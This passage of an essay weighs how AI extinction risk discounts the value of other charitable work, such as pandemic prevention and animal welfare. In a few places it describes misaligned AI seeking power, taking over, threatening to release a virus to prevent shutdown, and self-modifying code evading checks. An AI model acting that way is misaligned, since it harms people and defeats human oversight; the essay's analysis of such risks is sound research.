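and the value of the project is roughly 0.08v multiplied by the number of years in the window. A project that takes time to set up loses those years from the total. The last column of the table is for one that needs eight years before it reduces any risk, such as a programme to develop new vaccines and build the factories to make them.

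| Years until safe AI ends the other dangers | Project that works immediately | Project that takes 8 years to start working |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8v | 7.4v |
| 50 | 4v | 3.4v |
| 20 | 1.6v | 1v |
| 10 | 0.8v | 0.16v |
| 5 | 0.4v | 0 |

Forecasts of AGI suggest how long the window might be. The median forecast from the 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety was 2033, about seven years away, which would make the fast project worth 0.56v. The expert panel's median of 2050 would make it worth 1.9v. Both figures assume that the other dangers end as soon as AGI arrives. If building the defences took another decade, the project would be worth an additional 0.8v.

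A short window weakens the mixture argument considerably. With a 5% credence in lasting safety and a window of a century, the pandemic project was worth 0.4v. If the window is only ten years, it is worth

0.05 × 0.8v + 0.95 × 0.0038v ≈ 0.044v

which is less than half its value in a world without AI risk. The slow project would be worth only about 0.012v. People who expect AI to arrive within a few years and then make the world safe can't use the 8v figure, even though their beliefs about what comes afterwards are the ones that produce it.

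Still, a single year of protection just before lasting safety is worth 0.08v, the same as a century of protection in a world where the AI danger passes but pandemics remain a threat for ever. For donors who care about distant generations, a short window can therefore be better than no window. This does not hold for donors who count only people alive today, because the window reduces the number of disasters they can prevent and they place no value on the long future after it.

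Work on natural risks loses the most value when the window is short, because those risks are so low. At Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century, the chance that a natural disaster kills everyone in the next ten years is about one in 100,000. Eliminating that risk entirely would be worth only 0.08v, a tenth of the value of the fast pandemic project over the same ten years. A telescope or deflection system that took 15 years to build would be finished too late.

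The window doesn't limit the value of reducing a one-off AI risk in the same way. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 200v if a safe future follows, whether the transition comes in ten years or a hundred. An earlier transition does leave less time to do the work.

People may be able to change the date of the transition. Slowing AI down by ten years would leave humanity exposed to pandemics for longer, adding about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If the extra time reduced the AI risk by even one percentage point, the delay would prevent about ten times as much risk as it added. The delay would also double the value of the fast pandemic project, from 0.8v to 1.6v, because the defences could be useful for 20 years instead of ten.

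## Would surviving the arrival of advanced AI make the world safe?

The largest values in the time of perils model require the risk of extinction to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% per century to 0.01%, and stay that low for thousands of centuries. Later AI systems would have to be safe too. Researchers have offered four main reasons to expect such a fall: AI could protect us, humanity could grow wiser, richer societies could buy more safety, and people could settle other planets.

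### Could AI protect humanity from everything else?

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single authority, or "singleton", that could manage every existential risk. It could detect engineered viruses early, stop people from building dangerous AI and prevent wars between great powers.

Thorstad set this argument aside in a footnote in both the working paper and the published version, because it raises more questions about AI than one paper could settle. Thorstad's conclusion that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false therefore rests on the arguments about wisdom, wealth and space. A donor who expects AI to be both the main danger and the main protection could accept all of those arguments and still believe the hypothesis.

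AI can bring lasting safety only if it can defend against every serious threat and stays aligned. It must also either stay in power or leave behind defences that work without it. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), written for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examines several of these conditions.

Defence against biological threats may be hard. If new technology makes it much easier to create a deadly pathogen than to stop one, even a very capable AI would have to prevent people from using that technology at all. Bernard warns that the surveillance this might require could be politically impossible. Wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. However, AI could prevent extinction without stopping every war or pandemic, as long as it made sure that enough people survived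 each one.

Roman Yampolskiy, who put the probability of doom at 99.99%, argues that nobody can guarantee permanent alignment. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument, controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. No complex software has ever done that. Mathematical checks on a program can approach certainty but never reach it, and an AI that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where the checks don't apply. Humanity also couldn't recover from a failure the way a company can recover from a cyberattack.

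This is a good argument that safety can't be guaranteed, but lasting safety doesn't require a guarantee. It depends on how often the protection fails and whether people can restore it. Suppose AI keeps the risk at 0.01% per century but has a 1% chance in each century of failing permanently, after which the risk returns to 20%. The future would then be worth about 100v instead of 10,000v. If people could restore the protection after one dangerous century, it would be worth nearly 500v. In both cases, a failure rate of 1% per century, which would be remarkably low for any human institution, removes at least 95% of the value of lasting safety.

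The protection could also end if a rival defeated it. Rendall, whose essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises Thorstad, accepts that some danger might remain unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Such an advantage may be possible, since Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might see a lock-in, in which values and institutions become fixed for a very long time. But lock-in could preserve a bad authority as easily as a good one. A worldwide dictatorship might keep the risk of extinction very low while making each century worth much less than v.

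### Bernard's 18 premises

Bernard divided the case for AI ending the time of perils into 18 premises. Some premises concern ethics and the quality of the future, because the full argument's conclusion is that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable.

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1. People will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable cost. 2. They will have strong incentives to use it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI will seek power. 5. Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are significant but won't kill everyone before aligned AI arrives. |
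| Aligned AI would keep the risk very low | 7. It can deal with all other existential risks. 8. It also ends the danger from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control an AI that simply does what its developers intend. 11. No unknown danger appears. |
| The future would be large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. Human lives are good. 14. Animals' lives aren't too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives aren't too bad. 16. Humanity doesn't meet aliens. |
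| Morality gives this future great weight | 17. The value of the future is the sum of the value of the lives in it. 18. Lives don't count for much less because they come later. |

If the argument's 18 premises are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. (At 25% each, it is 0.0000000015%, though Bernard's footnote gives a figure a hundred times higher.) Bernard thinks that a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable basing decisions on chances below 1%.

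Bernard meant these figures only as an illustration and acknowledged that they may commit the "multiple stage fallacy". Dividing a prediction into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost any prediction look very unlikely. The steps here are also connected, since an AI that can deal with engineered pandemics is more likely to be able to deal with misaligned AI too. Some steps may be unnecessary. A commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that the argument works even if AI is the only serious danger, and Bernard agreed. When another commenter, Michael Plant, asked which premises were weakest, Bernard said he was least sure that AI would keep the risk very low, and called the absence of unknown dangers the least plausible premise.

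Only premises 7 to 11 affect how much AI risk should lower the value of other work. The others don't, because a donor who fears AI already accepts that the risk is high now, and the calculations in v assume only that later centuries are about as good as this one. If each of the five premises has a 50% chance, the chance that all of them are true is about 3%. At 25% each, it is 0.1%. If premise 7 has a 50% chance, and each of the other four has an 80% chance given that the ones before it are true, it is 20%.

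A credence in lasting safety of about 1.2% was enough to make the pandemic prevention project as valuable as it would be without AI risk, if the project had the whole century to work. So a donor who gives each of the five premises a 50% chance has little reason to abandon the project because of AI, while one who gives each a 25% chance should think that AI removes almost nine tenths of its value.

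### Rendall's critique of Thorstad

Rendall agrees with Thorstad that safety must be permanent and cover every major danger. But a benign singleton, space settlement or something nobody has foreseen might achieve that. Rendall therefore gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. This estimate is closer to Bernard's analysis than it looks, because if each of premises 7 to 11 has a 55% to 63% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is between 5% and 10%.

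When a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that it was a subjective judgement but that 0.5% seemed too low. The estimate is reasonable as one person's view, but it gives someone who starts with a much lower estimate no reason to raise it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* also objects to treating the risk as a known constant. AI may be a one-off danger, and superintelligence may be impossible and so pose no danger at all. The background risk from everything else is uncertain too. If Stern's hazard rate of 0.1% a year and Ng's upper limit of 0.01% are equally credible, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. A constant rate of 0.017% a year would give the same chance, and that rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

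Rendall adds that most existential risks probably wouldn't kill everyone. After a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, the survivors' descendants might live on until an asteroid or supervolcano killed them. This is a good reason to think nuclear war is less likely to cause extinction than to cause collapse. The argument applies less to AI, which Rendall accepts could kill us all.

### Could humanity become wise enough?

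Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice declines and people become used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who could still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Better institutions might make humanity as a whole more patient, even if the average person did not change.

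Thorstad objects that none of this explains how the risk could fall so far. A country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens ignores 95% of the deaths in a human extinction. A united world would count all of them, but that would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to whoever decides. Even if the risk also fell by a factor of 20, from 20% per century to 1%, the future would be worth only 99v. Better institutions could also make governments more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

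The factor of 20 limits how much more a united world would care about extinction, not how much safer it would be. If a cheap precaution could stop most disasters, a small increase in concern might be enough for every country to adopt it. Improvements can also multiply. Three changes that each made extinction 13 times less likely would together reduce the risk by a factor of about 2,200. Thorstad grants that a combination of virtues might be enough, but nobody has yet described one in enough detail to test.

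### Would richer societies buy more safety?

Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that extinction risk could follow a similar curve. In his original model, the hazard rate is

h = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the total amount of ordinary consumption, which raises the risk, and H is the total amount of safety goods, which lower it. The constants k, ε and β determine how strong these effects are.

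Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a different equation:

h = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. But if people keep their consumption at its old level, x halves, which alone would divide the risk by four. Together, the two changes halve the risk.

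People in a poor society need extra consumption too badly to give it up for safety. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose if everyone dies, so at some point they begin to pay for safety. Whether the risk then falls fast enough depends on η, the number in the Ramsey equation that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. If η is above 1, doubling consumption cuts that value by more than half, and humanity has some chance of never destroying itself. If η is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or levels off, and extinction is eventually certain.

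In one illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set η at 1.5, growth in technology at 2% a year and today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year. With these values, the risk begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never destroying itself. But the model's long-run formula has the risk falling by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve and roughly 1,800 years to reach 0.01% per century.

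The time of perils argument can still hold when the danger lasts this long, because a slow fall in risk can be almost as good as a quick one, as long as it continues. In Thorstad's results, a project loses most of its value if the danger continues for ten centuries, but those results keep the risk at 20% throughout. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% in the next century and halves in every century after that. It takes 11 centuries to reach about 0.01%, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving them. If the risk stayed at 20% for all 11, the chance would be 9%.

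Thorstad called the 2020 model probably the best argument for the time of perils, but objected that it treats consumption as the source of dangers that come from technology. Advances in machine learning and biology make AI and bioterrorism more dangerous however much people consume. In the 2024 version, technology raises the risk directly, which answers this objection.

The 2024 model does not resolve Thorstad's doubt about whether a society can always buy more safety. Safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model assumes that β is greater than α, which means that a richer society can always reduce the risk without consuming less than before. If that assumption is false, extinction is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

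The model also assumes that a single planner makes the best decisions for everyone. But safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post about the original model, quoted this as the researcher Carl Shulman's main objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results could weaken or reverse if policy is bad enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how AI could cause such a failure. If an AI's values become fixed before people notice that growth is raising the risk, the extra spending on safety may never happen.

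These are reasons to treat the 65% as an example of what the equations allow. The calculation behind it also starts from a risk of 0.1% a year, only a fifteenth of the 1.5% that the donor with the school programme expects. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, concluded that the model should change an undecided reader's mind only a little, because one equation greatly simplifies everything that could affect the risk. The same criticism applies to the newer equation.

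### Would other planets protect us?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is the only realistic way for humanity to survive in the long run. Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. If people lived on six planets, each with an independent 20% chance of disaster per century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be below 0.01%.

Settling other planets would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural causes make up very little of the total risk, and AI could spread from one planet to another. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take control of all life on Earth but not of a few colonists on Mars. Even if only 1% of disasters on Earth could reach every settlement, the risk of extinction would still be at least 0.2% per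 century, however many planets people lived on.

Settling other star systems might eventually make humanity safer. If nothing can travel faster than light, people there could have years to prepare for a threat from Earth. But settling those systems would take many millennia, so it can't end the danger soon. Some critics also think that expanding into space would make extinction more likely by causing military conflict.

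### New dangers after AI

Thorstad points out that the usual reason for thinking extinction risk is high now also suggests that it will rise. People worry because new technologies can do unprecedented damage, and later technologies will probably be more powerful. Bernard describes several futures in which aligned AI arrives and the risk stays high. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or it might advance fields such as bioengineering faster than anyone can control them.

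In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. An AI that faithfully obeys its user could help a terrorist design a virus. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger, and Nielsen argues that much alignment research brings it closer by speeding up progress.

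*The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case in which the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth raises the risk by the same amount every year. If that amount were 0.01 percentage points and the risk started at zero, humanity would have a 60% chance of lasting 100 years but only a 13% chance of lasting 200, so surviving the arrival of AI would be worth little.

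The world's safety after advanced AI arrives depends largely on whether the supply of dangerous inventions runs out. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls could destroy civilisation. If ten dangerous inventions remain and each has a 2% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 18%, whether people make all ten within a decade with AI's help or over ten centuries. Faster research would only end the danger sooner. If dangerous inventions never run out and people get no better at handling them, extinction is certain eventually, and faster research brings it closer.

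New inventions can also remove old dangers, as vaccines do, so stopping all progress would leave humanity with its existing dangers for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in a later version of their paper that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

AI could pose both one-off and recurring risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that half the risk during AI's development comes from steps to higher levels of capability, while the other half builds up with the time spent at each level. The time-dependent half would continue after the last step unless someone reduced it. In the model, safety research produces lasting knowledge, and a fixed amount of research halves the hazard rate from then on. About 11 halvings would reduce a risk of 20% per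 century to 0.01%, if the knowledge still worked against systems nobody had yet imagined.

### The assumptions that matter most

The table shows how much the project that cuts this century's 1% pandemic risk by a tenth is worth in different worlds after AI. The figures are based on a 20% chance that AI kills everyone this century, and the project has the whole century to work. Without the risk from AI, the project would be worth 0.1v.

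| World after this century | Value of surviving this century | Value of the pandemic project |
|---|---|---|
| The risk stays at 20% per century | 5v | 0.004v |
| AI keeps the risk at 0.01%, but has a 1% chance per century of failing for good | about 100v | 0.08v |
| The same, but people can restore the protection after one century | about 500v | 0.4v |
| The risk is 20% next century and halves every century until it reaches 0.01% | about 6,500v | 5v |
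| The risk falls to 0.01% at once and stays there | 10,000v | 8v |

If the danger starts at 20% and keeps halving, the pandemic project is worth about 60 times as much as it is if AI provides almost perfect safety at once but that safety might permanently fail. A donor's view of how quickly the world becomes safe therefore matters less than their view of whether the safety lasts. Whether it lasts depends on whether defences can keep up with new weapons, whether people could recover if those defences failed, and whether whoever controls the most powerful AI would keep paying for protection after centuries in which nothing went wrong.

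## When is multiplying by the chance of survival the wrong calculation?

Multiplying a project's late benefits by the chance of survival is correct only if the project doesn't change the risk from AI and its late benefits would disappear in an AI catastrophe. The project must also do about as much good in the futures that humanity survives as in an average future. Bed nets come close to meeting all of these conditions. Biosecurity, diplomacy and animal welfare laws often don't, and in some cases AI risk makes this work more valuable.

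### Work that changes the risk from AI

A project that affects AI risk does good directly, and it also makes humanity more or less likely to survive. Let D be the direct value of its late benefits if humanity survives, S the survival probability without the project, ΔS the amount by which the project changes that probability, and F the value of everything that survival secures. Then

expected value ≈ S × D + ΔS × F

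(The exact formula also includes ΔS × D, which is too small to matter. Benefits due before the danger count in full.)

The second term can be larger than the first even when ΔS is tiny. Suppose a $10 million programme helps rival governments track disease outbreaks together. It saves 100,000 years of life, about what GiveWell's best charities would achieve with the money, and all of them come after the danger from AI has passed. If the survival probability is 80%, the first term is 80,000 life-years. About 8 billion people are alive today, and if they have 40 years left on average, F is 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years for a donor who counts only them. Now suppose that officials who meet through the programme later help their governments agree on limits for AI. If that raises the survival probability by one in four million, the second term is also 80,000 life-years. For a donor who counts the 10¹⁶ future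 life-years in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, an increase of one in 125 billion would be enough.

Because these thresholds are so low, a donor could use the second term to justify almost anything. Nobody can measure a change of one in four million in the chance that humanity survives, and a change of that size in the wrong direction would cancel all of the programme's direct value. Good intentions don't guarantee that the change will be in the right direction. People who were worried about AI risk founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have since made AI much more capable. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of shifting power from AI companies to governments, which could be good if governments respond sensibly to early warnings but bad if they are reckless enough to start a nuclear war over something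 minor.

If the programme is equally likely to raise or lower the survival probability by one in a million, the second term is zero on average. If the donor thinks there is a 60% chance that it raises the probability and a 40% chance that it lowers it, the average change is an increase of one in five million, worth 64,000 life-years. This slight difference in odds adds almost as much value as the lives the programme saves directly. A donor should therefore have a specific reason for thinking one direction more likely, such as evidence that earlier health agreements made arms control easier.

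Biosecurity can also reduce AI risk in a more specific way. AI systems can't catch diseases, so one trying to seize power might release an engineered virus, or threaten to do so if people tried to shut it down. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the biosecurity estimate that Thorstad recalculated, was running the biosecurity programme of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, in 2025. In a podcast interview that year for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that good defences could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems, a strategy known as deterrence by denial. One such defence is a reusable mask that filters out 99% of particles and lasts 20 years in storage. He said donors could stockpile 30 million of them for essential workers for $300 million.

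The pandemic project that cuts a 1% risk to 0.9% was worth 0.1v without AI and 0.08v with a one-off AI risk of 20%. Suppose that its defences also cut the AI risk from 20% to 19.9%, by stopping a few attacks in which AI would have used a virus. That adds

0.99 × 0.001 × 100v ≈ 0.1v

and brings the total to about 0.18v, nearly twice what the project would be worth in a world without AI risk. Even a cut from 20% to 19.98% would be enough to cancel the loss. A flat AI discount on biosecurity, whether 20% or 40%, can therefore be wrong even about the direction of the change.

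Wiblin called the idea that AI might use biological weapons "all a bit speculative". An AI that could kill everyone with a virus might also have other methods, in which case blocking the virus would save nobody. Defences against viruses would help most if the AI were weaker and had few options, or if people would catch it while it looked for another method.

Even if a side effect on AI risk is real, it's seldom a good reason to choose a project. Suppose the donor could spend the same $10 million on talks about AI, which would raise the survival probability by one in a million. The talks would be worth 320,000 life-years, compared with 160,000 for the disease programme including its side effect. The best project for public health is unlikely to also be the best one for AI safety, so a donor who relies on the side effect should compare the project with work aimed directly at AI.

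### Benefits that outlast a catastrophe

Some benefits continue after an AI catastrophe, and a few arrive only because of one. Let k be the benefit that a project produces after a catastrophe, as a fraction of what it would have produced in the same years without one. For a single danger, the discount becomes

discount = p × (1 − k) × the share of benefits due after the danger

If k is 0, the result is the same as in the basic calculation. For a project whose benefits all come after a 20% risk of extinction, the discount is 10% if k is 0.5 and 0% if k is 1. If k is 3, the discount is −40%, so the risk makes the project 40% more valuable.

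One reason for k to be above zero is that many people might survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average a takeover kills about half of humanity. He thinks many people might survive mainly because an AI that cared about us even slightly might keep us alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually control. He still expects many deaths, because killing people could make the takeover easier.

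A commenter thought there was no more than a 10% to 15% chance that such an AI would care about us even a little. The commenter argued that if developers managed to give an AI real concern for humans, it probably wouldn't take over. An AI that had learned a distorted version of that concern might prefer crude simulations of humans who praise it all day.

On Greenblatt's numbers, a donor who expects a 20% chance of takeover should put the chance of extinction at 5%. A child saved by a bed net would have a 50% chance of surviving a takeover, so k would be about 0.5 and the late benefits would lose 10% of their value, assuming the child's later life was as good as before. For the school programme, k would be closer to 0, because its pupils might survive but higher wages would be of little use to people an AI kept alive in a shelter. Donors whose 20% is already the chance that everyone dies,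 as in the middle profile, should not reduce it.

Refuges and stores of seeds and tools are worth very little unless a catastrophe happens, so they become more valuable as the danger grows. If AI raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors from 1% to 5%, a store that would help them rebuild becomes five times as valuable. The store helps only if enough people survive and the AI either breaks down or leaves them alone. Levin doubts that such cases are common (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*). He thinks humans would fight back if an AI's expanding industry threatened to kill them, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI catastrophe would rarely leave survivors who need such a store.

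#### Animals and the AI systems that replace us

Most work for animals would lose its benefits if humanity went extinct, even though animals could survive. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* notes that without humans, predators would probably kill most farmed animals, while horses and dogs would come to resemble their wild ancestors. A ban on cages can't help hens that no longer exist, so its future benefits should still be multiplied by the chance that humanity survives.

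Whether wild animals survive human extinction depends on its cause. An engineered virus, or an AI that destroyed us and then failed to keep itself running, could kill every human and leave most other species unharmed. An AI that stayed in control and covered the Earth with factories would probably kill the animals too, as in the scenarios that Eliezer Yudkowsky describes. Suppose a project permanently wipes out a parasite that eats wild animals alive, and that one in four AI catastrophes would leave those animals living much as before. Then k is 0.25, and a 20% risk reduces the project's expected late benefits by 15% instead of 20%. But few projects have such lasting effects in the wild, and the post says that futures humanity doesn't control are almost impossible to influence.

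Work that shapes the values of AI systems could matter more after a takeover than before it. While humans are in charge, laws and customers can protect animals from an AI that cares nothing for them. After a takeover, the AI's own values may be their only protection. If protecting some animals would take as few of the AI's resources as Greenblatt thinks protecting people would, a slight concern for them could be enough. Research on animal suffering might help create that concern if developers train AI on it. The commenter's objection about distorted values applies here too, and the AI might also lose the concern as it changes itself. A donor can reasonably apply little or no extinction discount to this work, but should allow for a high chance that it fails.

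The discount can also be negative in a bad future that people survive. Suppose a law protects a billion farmed animals a year, and there is a 20% chance that AI helps to create a permanent regime with three times as many farms. If the law were certain to last under that regime, it would be worth three times as much there (k = 3), and its expected value would rise by 40%. If it had only a 25% chance of lasting, k would be 0.75 and the discount would be 5%. Donors who treat every existential catastrophe as extinction would take 20% off the law's value in both cases.

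The possibility of large-scale suffering also affects F, the value of the future that survival secures. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that our terrible treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds that we saw mainly as tools. If a donor thinks F is negative, any project that makes humanity more likely to survive does harm through the second term of the formula. That is a minority view, but a donor who is unsure whether the future will be good should also use a smaller F, which makes side effects on AI risk less important.

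### Are the futures we survive different from the rest?

To multiply a project's value by the chance of survival, you need its value in the futures where humanity survives. Most people use its average value across all futures, which can be too high or too low if the same things affect both the project and humanity's chance of surviving AI.

Suppose governments are equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving AI if they are competent and a 65% chance if they aren't, or 80% on average. A school programme that relies on the state to pay teachers is worth 120 units under competent governments and 60 under incompetent ones, or 90 on average. Multiplying the two averages gives 72 units, but the correct expected value is

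0.5 × 0.95 × 120 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 60 = 76.5

so the discount is 15% instead of 20%. A private programme that replaces bad state schools might have the opposite pattern, with a value of 60 units under competent governments and 120 under incompetent ones. Its expected value would be 67.5 units, a discount of 25%.

If the risk of extinction is 20%, humanity survives in 80% of futures, so a project that never does harm can be worth at most 25% more in those futures than it is on average. If the risk is 90%, the project's value in the futures where humanity survives could be anywhere from zero to ten times its average.

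*Focusing on Flourishing* describes how unusual the surviving futures may be if survival is unlikely. In those futures, terrorists may have destroyed the data centres, a small group may have used AI to seize power, or civilisation may have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. A new law might not last through any of these events, so it could be worth much less than its supporters expected even if humanity survived. But survival might also depend on something that changes little else. If a 1% chance of survival depended entirely on the random numbers at the start of one AI system's training, the surviving futures would be quite ordinary, and the law would be worth about as much in them as in any other.

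The essay also gives an example in which thinking about survival changes a person's moral beliefs. If humans are special in some way, animals may matter less than we do, and it may be impossible to build machines as clever as us. Humanity is more likely to survive if nobody can build such machines. Assuming that we survive therefore makes it more likely that humans are special, and in the example it lowers the chance that animals matter as much as humans from 59% to 34%. A donor to animal welfare probably shouldn't cut a budget because of this example, since the numbers are only illustrative and the link between what machines can do and how much a hen's suffering matters is doubtful.

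#### When one risk is high, another may be low

The discount for AI risk may be smaller for biosecurity work, because the risk from viruses may be higher in cases where the risk from AI is lower. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will speed up biology in general, and so bring people closer to knowing how to make a virus that kills everyone, even if the AI refuses to help with weapons. This danger lasts until AI is powerful enough to prevent such attacks. If AI becomes that powerful very quickly, people have little time to make the virus or to make the AI safe. Slower progress gives them more time for both, so the risk from viruses may be higher and the risk from AI lower.

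Suppose the two cases are equally likely. In the fast case, the AI risk is 35% and the pandemic risk is 0.2%. In the slow case, they are 5% and 1.8%. The averages are the familiar 20% and 1%. A project that cuts the pandemic risk by a tenth now raises the chance of survival by

0.5 × 0.65 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.0018 = 0.00092

compared with 0.0008 if the two risks were independent. With a future worth 100v, the project is worth 0.092v, so AI removes only about 8% of its value. The project does most of its good in slow futures, which humanity is likely to survive if nobody releases a virus.

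One commenter objected that, under this argument, AI speeds up dangerous research but not the work of managing it. In computer security, for example, defenders who get a powerful AI model slightly early can use it to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Another replied that defence may be much harder in biology, because nobody can repair every living thing. If defenders keep up, the pandemic risk in the slow case will be lower, and the correlation will raise the project's value by less.

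The futures that a project saves can also differ from other surviving futures. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) gives an example in which we don't know whether humans can become permanently peaceful. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so preventing an impact saves an average world. Nuclear war is more likely in a violent world, so preventing it mostly saves violent worlds, whose futures may be worse. The difference between careful and reckless societies, in the discussion of lasting safety, affected the value of preventing pandemics in a similar way.

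The difference can be large. Suppose peaceful and violent worlds are equally likely, with futures worth 100 and 20 units. The chance that nuclear war causes extinction is 0.1% in the peaceful world and 1.9% in the violent one. Halving an average risk of 1% in a future worth 60 units on average would seem to add 0.3 units. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.0005 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.0095 × 20 = 0.12

which is less than half as much. A reader replied that a war that starts by accident tells us little about how violent people are. Trammell granted that much of the work on nuclear safety prevents accidents, so there might not be much difference between that work and deflecting asteroids. The same distinction matters for AI. If AI kills everyone because of an obscure technical mistake, preventing that saves a fairly ordinary world. If it happens because companies and governments are reckless, the world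 that survives may still be reckless, and may soon face another danger.

### Counting the same risk twice

Many funders already use a yearly discount rate that includes some chance of catastrophe. If they add a separate AI discount without changing the rate, they may count part of the AI risk twice.

Suppose a funder discounts benefits by 3% a year, including half a percentage point for AI catastrophes and half a point for all other catastrophes. A benefit of 100 units due in 30 years is worth about 41 units today. The funder then estimates a 20% chance of extinction from AI in year 10 and multiplies by 0.8, which gives 33 units. This counts the risk from AI twice, because the 3% rate already included a smaller allowance for it. The funder should first remove the half point for AI, which leaves a rate of 2.5% and a value of about 48 units, and then multiply by 0.8 to get 38.

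The estimate of the benefit may also include the risk already. Suppose a charity asks forecasters how many hens will be living outside cages in 2050 because of its campaign. They expect 100 million if humanity survives and none if it doesn't. If they put the chance of survival at 80%, their average forecast is 80 million. Multiplying this by 0.8 again would count the risk twice and give 64 million. The charity can avoid this mistake by asking for a forecast that assumes humanity survives.

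Cook's model of fast and slow projects could lead to the same error. Its discount for the arrival of AGI already includes the cases in which AGI kills everyone, so a donor who uses it shouldn't take off anything more for extinction from AI.

Donors who add risks together can also count the same risk twice. Suppose the estimated risk of extinction is 20% from AI and 3% from pandemics, and both figures include the same two percentage points for viruses that AI designs or releases. The total is about 21%, not 23%. Snyder-Beattie puts the risk of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes, and he mentions AI as one possible attacker. A donor who adds his estimate to an estimate of AI risk should count the risk of viruses that AI designs or releases in only one of the two.

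## What discounts do charities, funders and markets apply?

Established funders don't offer donors a separate discount for extinction risk. GiveWell and Giving What We Can use yearly rates that combine the chance of catastrophe with other reasons for valuing later benefits less. Rethink Priorities has published a large discount specifically for AI, but it also covers the chance that AI makes other work unnecessary.

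### The Cross-Cause Fund's 40% cut

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. These work on global health, lead poisoning, animal welfare, nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. To compare them, Rethink Priorities cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of every fund except the AI safety fund by 40%.

A forum user asked where the 40% figure came from, and a member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that it was an approximation with no rigorous model behind it. The team member had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI laboratories, and then used their own judgement to choose 40%. A formal survey of experts might replace this estimate later.

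The team has described the cut in two ways. In the launch announcement, the score of all other work is cut by X% under a worldview that includes an X% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe. Webster described it similarly in *Cross-Cause Fund* when the fund made its first grants, of just over $700,000. But in the forum discussion, the team member said the 40% also covered the possibility that AI reduces or eliminates the effect of other work without killing anyone.

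A donor who took 40% to be the chance of extinction would therefore overestimate it. For example, someone might expect a 20% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 25% chance that AI makes the project pointless. The project then keeps 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of its value, and extinction accounts for only half of the 40% cut.

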